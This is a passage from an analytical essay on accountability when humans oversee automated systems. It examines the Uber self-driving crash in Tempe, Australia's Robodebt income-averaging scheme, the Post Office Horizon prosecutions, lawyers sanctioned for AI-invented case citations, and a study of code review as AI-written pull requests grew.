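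State rules did little to make up for these weaknesses. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit one. At the federal level, companies could choose whether to send the road safety regulator a safety self-assessment. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

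### The prosecution of the operator

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to nearby Yavapai County because its own prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a letter that March, Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons for this finding, as Jones Day noted, and left open the possibility of a case against Vasquez.

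Polk's letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety practices. Those findings might not have changed her decision, because the NTSB does not decide who is at fault, and a company can manage risk badly without committing a crime that a prosecutor can prove. Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether the evidence was too weak or the law did not cover Uber's conduct.

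In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). If she completes it, the court can reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Uber had meanwhile settled with Herzberg's family and announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, a price reported in BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

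### A moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a person in a complex automated system can become, by accident or by intention, the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

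Parts of the Tempe case fit this description closely. Uber's software handed emergencies to the operator without alerting her to the handover. Arizona had looser requirements for companies that put a person in the car. Vasquez was the only party to face criminal charges, although several of Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely.

It is harder to show that she lacked control. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, and watching the road was her main duty. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but she had so little time only because she didn't look up until one second before impact.

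The timing of Vasquez's distraction weakens the defence that automation itself made her stop watching. Her account began streaming at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not gradually slip during that drive. Bainbridge argued that automation does make people stop watching, and the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She may have become complacent over the 73 times she had completed the route in autonomous mode, but there is no review of earlier footage to show whether she had.

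Her distraction was also foreseeable. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* groups the crash with others in which drivers relied too much on automation, and reports that investigators have called for more attention to predictable misuse. Uber had especially good reason to expect distraction because it had already caught 18 operators with phones. A company that knows its safeguard often fails has a duty to add another, even if the people acting as the safeguard are also at fault.

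Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road. She would probably also have lived if Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on, or had written software that remembered her earlier positions. Vasquez was at fault, but her fault drew attention away from other people's. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes that effect well, but using it to treat Vasquez as merely a victim of the system would excuse too much.

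### Negligence and deference

The article by Jovchevski and colleagues that distinguishes two explanations of automation bias also distinguishes two forms of it. In weak automation bias, a person follows an automated cue, or the absence of one, without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has taken in the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and call the strong form epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

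By these definitions, Vasquez showed weak automation bias. The car's silence suggested that all was well, and she did not look at the road, where she could have seen that it wasn't. Jovchevski and colleagues make an exception when checking would require unreasonable effort, for example under an excessive workload. That exception does not apply to Vasquez, since she had been driving for only about 45 minutes and just had to look up.

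But their standard could be unfair to other operators. They count evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise would recognise it "with optimal cognitive effort". Nobody makes an optimal effort for a whole shift, so a driver who has watched the road carefully for three hours and misses one pedestrian may fail this test without being negligent.

The Volvo drivers are closer to the strong form, because they saw the object and still relied on the car. Jovchevski and colleagues require only that the person register the contrary evidence. But most of the drivers who crashed said they had not realised in time that they needed to act, so they may not have considered whether to trust the car or their own judgement. They had looked, so their failure was not the neglect that defines the weak form. Calling it deference assumes that they decided to trust the car, and three seconds may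 not have been long enough for that.

An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which the article describes, shows deference more clearly. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 worse estimates as automation bias.

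This makes the label depend partly on luck. If an expert switches to the AI's answer for the same reasons in two cases, the switch counts as bias when the AI was wrong and as good judgement when it was right. One reviewer of the article made the related objection that a person who lacks confidence in their own judgement may defer rationally. The reply is that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. That definition is reasonable, but following a single wrong answer does not show that trust was excessive. To show that, researchers would need to know how often the AI was right in similar cases and what the expert knew about its record.

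The article accepts that deferring to a reliable system can be rational, especially when people cannot check it. It objects morally to operators who follow the system despite evidence that it is wrong, arguing that they give up some of their autonomy and fail in their duty to exercise human judgement. The argument from duty is stronger when other people's safety is at stake, because a pedestrian has more reason to care whether an operator brakes than whether the operator acts autonomously.

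### Gaps in responsibility and many hands

Some philosophers think that nobody may fairly be held responsible for crashes like this one. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. When that happens, he argues, it would be unjust to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

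The Tempe crash is a poor example of such a gap. People at Uber could not have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but they could predict that an experimental system would sometimes misclassify a person. They also decided how the software would respond, writing the rule that erased earlier positions and the one that delayed braking. Critics of Matthias can generalise from this that anyone who puts an unpredictable machine on a public road is responsible for taking precautions suited to its unpredictability. Matthias's argument remains persuasive where everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine still did something nobody could have foreseen. Such a case may involve a gap, or it may simply be an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

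Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to find anyone who caused or intended the harm and could have prevented it. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people. The engineers who delayed braking could point to the operator as the safeguard, and the managers who removed the second operator could point to the new tablet. Each decision was easier to defend as long as another safeguard worked.

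One objection is that this confuses a practical problem with a moral one. Several people can each be fully responsible for their own carelessness, as two drivers are when they both run a red light. Another is that an organisation can answer for decisions that no single employee controlled. Nissenbaum herself favoured clearer standards of care and strict liability for software makers, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless. These measures would make it easier to compensate victims, but they would not help a prosecutor prove that a particular person or company was guilty of a crime.

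### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public might also have blamed Vasquez more than the car. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either could be a human or a machine. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, as Vasquez and the car did in Tempe, people put less blame on the machine.

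There is no agreed correct share of blame for each side, so this result doesn't prove that people blame humans unfairly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* gives stronger evidence. It argues that long periods of supervising automation reduce a driver's ability to take over, and that fair judgements should allow for this. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still mainly blamed the driver, which is the pattern Elish described. However, both studies used short descriptions of crashes, while jurors hear days of evidence about what a company knew.

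In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami heard such evidence about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. He looked down for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had also been pressing the accelerator.

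The jury put 67% of the fault on the distracted driver and 33% on Tesla, consistent with the experiments, in which people blamed the human more. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The Florida jury could divide the fault because it was deciding a civil claim for damages. Prosecutors in Arizona had to decide separately whether Vasquez and Uber had each committed a crime, and a decision not to charge Uber did not mean that it bore no fault. Tesla's driver was a customer, but Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had trained and could watch on camera. Uber therefore had more control over her behaviour than Tesla had over its driver's, and arguably more responsibility for it. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided how much responsibility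 it bore.

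## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded money back when it calculated that someone had been overpaid. Uber paid an operator to catch its software's mistakes, but the Australian government left that work to the people who received the demands. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission (a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence) into the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her preface and overview, in which she calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

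The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law.

### A year's pay in equal fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Employers told the tax office only how much they had paid someone and over what period, and they could give the whole tax year even if the person had worked for only part of it. If a recipient agreed with the employer's figure, or didn't explain why it differed from the earnings they had reported, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period.

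Suppose a single woman without children is out of work and earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the 2014–15 tax year. She receives the full rate of Newstart Allowance, the unemployment benefit of the time, which is about A$515 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

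Under the income test then in force, the first A$100 of income in a fortnight made no difference to the benefit. Each dollar between A$100 and A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore reduced it by

0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 750 = A$525

This is more than the whole payment, so the software concludes that she should have received nothing.

| | What happened | After averaging |
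|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each working fortnight | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | A$515 | A$0 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | about A$6,700 |

With the 10% penalty that DHS could add, she would owe nearly A$7,400, although she had reported her income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

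Averaging would not have harmed her if her employer had given the right dates. But it could give the wrong result even for people who worked throughout the period. Under this test, someone who earns A$400 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$165 of benefit. Averaging treats them as earning A$200 in each fortnight, which reduces their benefit by only A$100 in total, so it can also hide a real overpayment.

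Such uneven incomes were normal. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the royal commission, explains that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of the year. In one financial year, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart and 325,000 stopped, according to a version of the article on Austaxpolicy.

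The software in the example does its arithmetic correctly, so a programmer who checked it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. A clerk would have found false debts almost at once by comparing its results with a few hundred sets of payslips. The real system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Fixing all the bugs would not have changed the woman's false debt.

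### Checking work moved to recipients

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years. Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected their real income.

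The new scheme was to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old pace. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the saving depended on keeping staff out of the process. Holmes found that this estimate was based on a mistaken idea of how much money could be recovered. A discrepancy was not necessarily a debt, and the officers' earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

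In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee concluded that the change had in essence outsourced the job of clarifying discrepancies from DHS to recipients. A DHS official told the committee that staff used to go to employers when a recipient had difficulty, and that the department was trying to remove the need for anybody to do so.

DHS reversed the burden of proof by using software that treated the lack of an answer from a recipient as grounds for a debt. Officers had always contacted recipients before approaching an employer, and there is a reasonable case for doing so, since recipients know better than any official whether they worked in a given month. But when officers got no useful answer, they went on to look for evidence.

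Many people had good reasons for not answering. DHS wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts that they no longer checked. Those who got the letter might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have predicted that most debts would be calculated by averaging.

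People who went online could end up worse off than if they had tried to prove their case. The initial letter told recipients to confirm their information on a website. The woman in the example would have seen her employer's name and an income of A$26,000 for the year, both correct, and might well have clicked to confirm them. Nobody would have warned her that the software would treat her answer as agreement to a debt calculated as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including in the months when she had no work.

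The interface was therefore as much a cause of the false debts as the averaging rule. DHS had not tested the screens on users before the launch and planned to do so the following year. After taking advice on human behaviour, its staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients couldn't find the error even when they knew the total was wrong. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

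Compliance officers could do little to help. Their managers told them to send recipients back to the website, which the officers themselves struggled to use. When the online system failed, DHS brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that short-term staff lacked expertise and that DHS refused reviews because people had no payslips or bank statements.

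The 2015 trials suggest that Robodebt would have gone wrong even if DHS had kept a human in the loop. DHS staff processed the trial cases by hand, but still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. A diligent officer applying that rule would have approved the woman's false debt. To stop it, officers would have needed the power to reject averaged income as evidence and the time to ask the employer for better evidence.

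### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, DSS's own lawyers advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, DHS officials told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the changes to the law. By 3 March, the proposal prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same.

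Holmes did not accept that this was an honest misunderstanding. The proposal still covered the same 866,857 reviews and promised nearly the same savings, so nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. Ministers who saw only the Cabinet papers, however, would have seen no sign of the problem.

In September 2016, DHS went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year. By Christmas, newspapers and social media were full of stories about plainly wrong debts. Some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister explaining how averaging produced false debts. Holmes concluded that the government should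 have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers defended it as a way of recovering taxpayers' money.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an inquiry. DSS gave him a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. That was untrue, because the original proposal had already included that step.

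In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported technical faults in the online system but said he was satisfied that it calculated debts accurately from the available information. His report did not address whether the law allowed averaging, yet ministers cited it to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside check that misses the main fault can do more harm than no check, because people who might have kept asking questions stop. An official who joined DHS in 2018 might have relied on the report in good faith, but the officials who had misled the Ombudsman could not claim to have done so.

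Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because tribunal members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS was supposed to refer important rulings like these to DSS, which could appeal against them. Instead, DHS usually corrected only the debt in question and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so another recipient with the same argument would probably never hear of them.

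DSS took notice of one tribunal decision in 2018 and asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft that arrived that August, the firm said that averaging employer-reported tax data was not a permissible way to determine someone's entitlement. DSS neither acted on the draft nor asked the firm to finalise it. Similarly, DHS paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report.

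Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly income. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data alone.

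Leveson's view of safety as a problem of control fits these events better than the Swiss cheese model. Lawyers, journalists and tribunal members all identified the fault, but officials repeatedly kept their findings from affecting the rule, so the warnings were not lost through random gaps in several layers of defence. DHS ran the scheme and DSS was responsible for its legal basis. This split made the problem of many hands worse, because officials in either department could assume that the other was dealing with the fault.

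### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

In 2020, the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunds. In *Fearful and forceless*, a commentary critical of the government, Jones puts the total unlawful debt at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people.

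These figures don't show how many people owed nothing. Some had been overpaid, and the government refunded them as well because it had never properly proved their debts. Holmes also noted that nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would have been too small to be worth collecting if DHS had seen the payslips.

Refunds did not compensate people for their distress or the time they had spent without the money. The first class action settlement, approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million, mainly as interest and including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the whole agreement was worth A$548.5 million,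 and people had until 6 March 2026 to register. Anyone who missed the deadline would get nothing, so victims who had changed address could again lose money by not answering a notice.

The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people will share the A$475 million (The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. In September, the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

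Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that began work in 2023. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, saying that the royal commission had already explored the officials' conduct and that the NACC could not impose a penalty (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the NACC's refusal and decided that an investigation was in the public interest (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

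The NACC published its findings on 11 March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The other four were Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. The NACC decided only that their conduct was not corrupt as its own Act defines corruption, and it did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* overstates this finding when it says that they "were cleared of wrongdoing".

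The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the investigation. The NACC can compel witnesses to answer its questions, but prosecutors generally can't use those answers against the people who gave them.

Several of Holmes's recommendations would address specific failures described here (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). She recommended that the new tribunal publish significant first-level decisions, that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that departments make their business rules available to independent experts. An expert who had read the averaging rule could have worked through the woman's case in a few minutes. Holmes also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to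 audit automated decisions. Services Australia says the government accepted all her recommendations at least in principle, but IDM reported in 2024 that no such body existed yet.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office wrongly accused people because its software was faulty. In 1999, it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon's errors had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament passed a law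 in 2024 that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

Better software testing could have found Horizon's bugs, but DHS's software would have passed any test of whether it averaged correctly. DHS also tried to remove officials from its decisions, while every Horizon prosecution involved investigators, lawyers and a court, and many of them believed the computer over the accused subpostmaster. The accused faced much the same difficulty in both scandals, because benefit recipients could not see how DHS had calculated their debts and subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's records of Horizon's errors.

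English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had criticised this requirement as impractical, and Parliament repealed it. That left an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant who produces such evidence can make the prosecution prove that the system was reliable, but whoever runs the system usually holds that evidence.

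The presumption saves courts a lot of pointless work, since few defendants have good reason to dispute the time on a text message. But it leads courts to judge a disputed result by the system's general reliability, when that result may be much less reliable. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts in a month. Five subpostmasters steal money, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at five other branches. The software is right about 99.95% of the branches, yet half of the subpostmasters with a reported shortfall are innocent.

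Bringing back the old rule might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard*, a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working properly. A Post Office or Fujitsu employee might have satisfied a court about Horizon just as easily. Paul Marshall, a barrister for some of the subpostmasters, and several colleagues proposed instead that anyone relying on disputed software should first disclose its known errors. The subpostmasters needed that disclosure most, but the proposal works only if the organisation keeps honest records and hands them over.

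From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It asked whether new rules should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but exclude material that a device only records, such as photographs and messages. Excluding recorded material would avoid most of the unnecessary work that led Parliament to repeal section 69. The distinction would be harder to apply to photographs that a phone sharpens automatically. Requiring only a certificate for each system would repeat the weakness that the store detective's evidence exposed.

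## Lawyers and programmers who sign for AI-written work

The subpostmasters could not see the records that might have cleared them, but a lawyer who files an argument written by a language model can check the court decisions it cites, which anyone can look up. A programmer who approves AI-written code can read it and run it. In both professions, a named person approves the text before it takes effect, so the cases below show how well human approval works when the approver can check the work.

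### How invented cases get into court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An American citation typically gives the parties' names, the volume and page of a law report, the court and the year. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and its training text contains many citations in this format. When asked for a decision that supports an argument, it can produce plausible names and numbers whether or not the decision exists. An invented citation is one kind of hallucination, the usual term for false material that a model presents as fact.

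A quick reader can easily miss an invented case. The citation is formatted correctly, and the case may fit the argument better than any real one because the model made it up to fit. A reader can catch the error only by searching for the decision and not finding it.

Some legal research tools search a database of real documents and have a language model write its answer from the results. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

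### Three rulings on the duty to check

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

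Peter LoDuca signed the filing, but his colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote in the sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, that there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, he also remarked that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after he questioned them, so the fine punished the cover-up as well as the failure to check.

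The English High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a claimant's lawyers had cited five fake authorities against a London council. *The insider* (Regan, 2025) notes that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. In the second, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client. The court held that lawyers must check the results of AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research, and gave guidance on how courts can respond if they don't. Because guidance alone had not been enough, it also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, which extends responsibility beyond the person who signs to the people who organise the work.

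A New York ruling in February 2026, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, had much harsher consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes how a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation. After she warned him, he submitted a proposed reply with another invented case. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. The judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

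Responsibility is much clearer in these cases than in the Tempe crash. Rafaela Vasquez had a few seconds to react, but a lawyer usually has days and can look up a citation in a minute or two. A lawyer who doesn't do so is hardly in a moral crumple zone. But someone else may still suffer for the lawyer's failure. The client in *Flycatcher* lost because the lawyer didn't make a check that only the lawyer was in a position to make.

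### What Charlotin's database counts

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

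The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The article argues that better detection is unlikely to explain the growth, since people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge in 2023 didn't notice that a cited case was invented, there is no ruling about it to find later, which weakens this argument.

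The number of cases in the database can grow even while the error rate falls. Suppose that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts mention half of those in their decisions. The database gains 500 cases. The next year, people file 300,000 AI-assisted documents, but only 0.5% contain an invented case. If courts still mention half, the database gains 750 cases, although the error rate has halved. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people actually file, so nobody can calculate the real error rate.

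A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. But the decline may partly reflect the time it takes him to find cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Few of the other 254 can date from the last two weeks of that year, so he must have found most of them late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

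Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict, which found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. If better tools mainly prevent invented citations, the remaining errors will be harder to spot, because anyone who looks up a misrepresented case will find that it exists.

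### Whether sanctions prevent the error

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that he hoped the publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Sanctions haven't stopped the errors, but there might have been more without them, since the use of language models grew a lot over the same period.

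Some people repeat the error after a warning. In addition to *Flycatcher*, Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a case in which a judge noticed signs of AI drafting in August 2025. The court sanctioned the plaintiff in September for other misconduct. The plaintiff then filed more motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, and the court sanctioned the plaintiff again in June 2026. But this plaintiff had a long history of vexatious lawsuits, and such cases can't show how often sanctions fail, because lawyers who start checking after a fine don't appear in the database again.

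LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who generally have no law licence to lose. They may not know that a model can invent a case, and they won't learn it from a fine given to a lawyer they have never heard of. Penalties are also harder to predict because they range from a warning to suspension for similar errors, according to Legal Reader.

Even a lawyer who knows the risk may not find checking worthwhile if the fine is the only concern. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $600. If one AI-drafted brief in 20 contains an invented case, courts catch half of those briefs, and the fine is $5,000, then skipping the check costs $125 on average. The lawyer's reputation and the client's case are worth far more than that, so checking is still the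 right choice. But software that checked all 60 citations in two minutes would reduce the cost to $10, which might encourage checking more than a larger fine would.

Lawyers were answerable for their filings before language models existed. In that respect they resemble the pilots in Skitka and Mosier's research, whose errors did not fall significantly when researchers made them accountable. Researchers could test whether sanctions work by comparing courts that introduced stricter penalties at different times. They would count the errors in a random sample of filings, not just the errors that judges noticed.

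### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request. A colleague reads the change, sometimes asks for corrections, and approves it before someone merges it into the main code. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it. The reviewer's approval resembles a lawyer's signature, but a reviewer who misses a fault doesn't usually face a fine, and the employer answers to the customers.

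*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

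| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times the level of early 2025. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

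Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code more easily than other code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowing for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The decline in human review seems to have affected the company's code in general.

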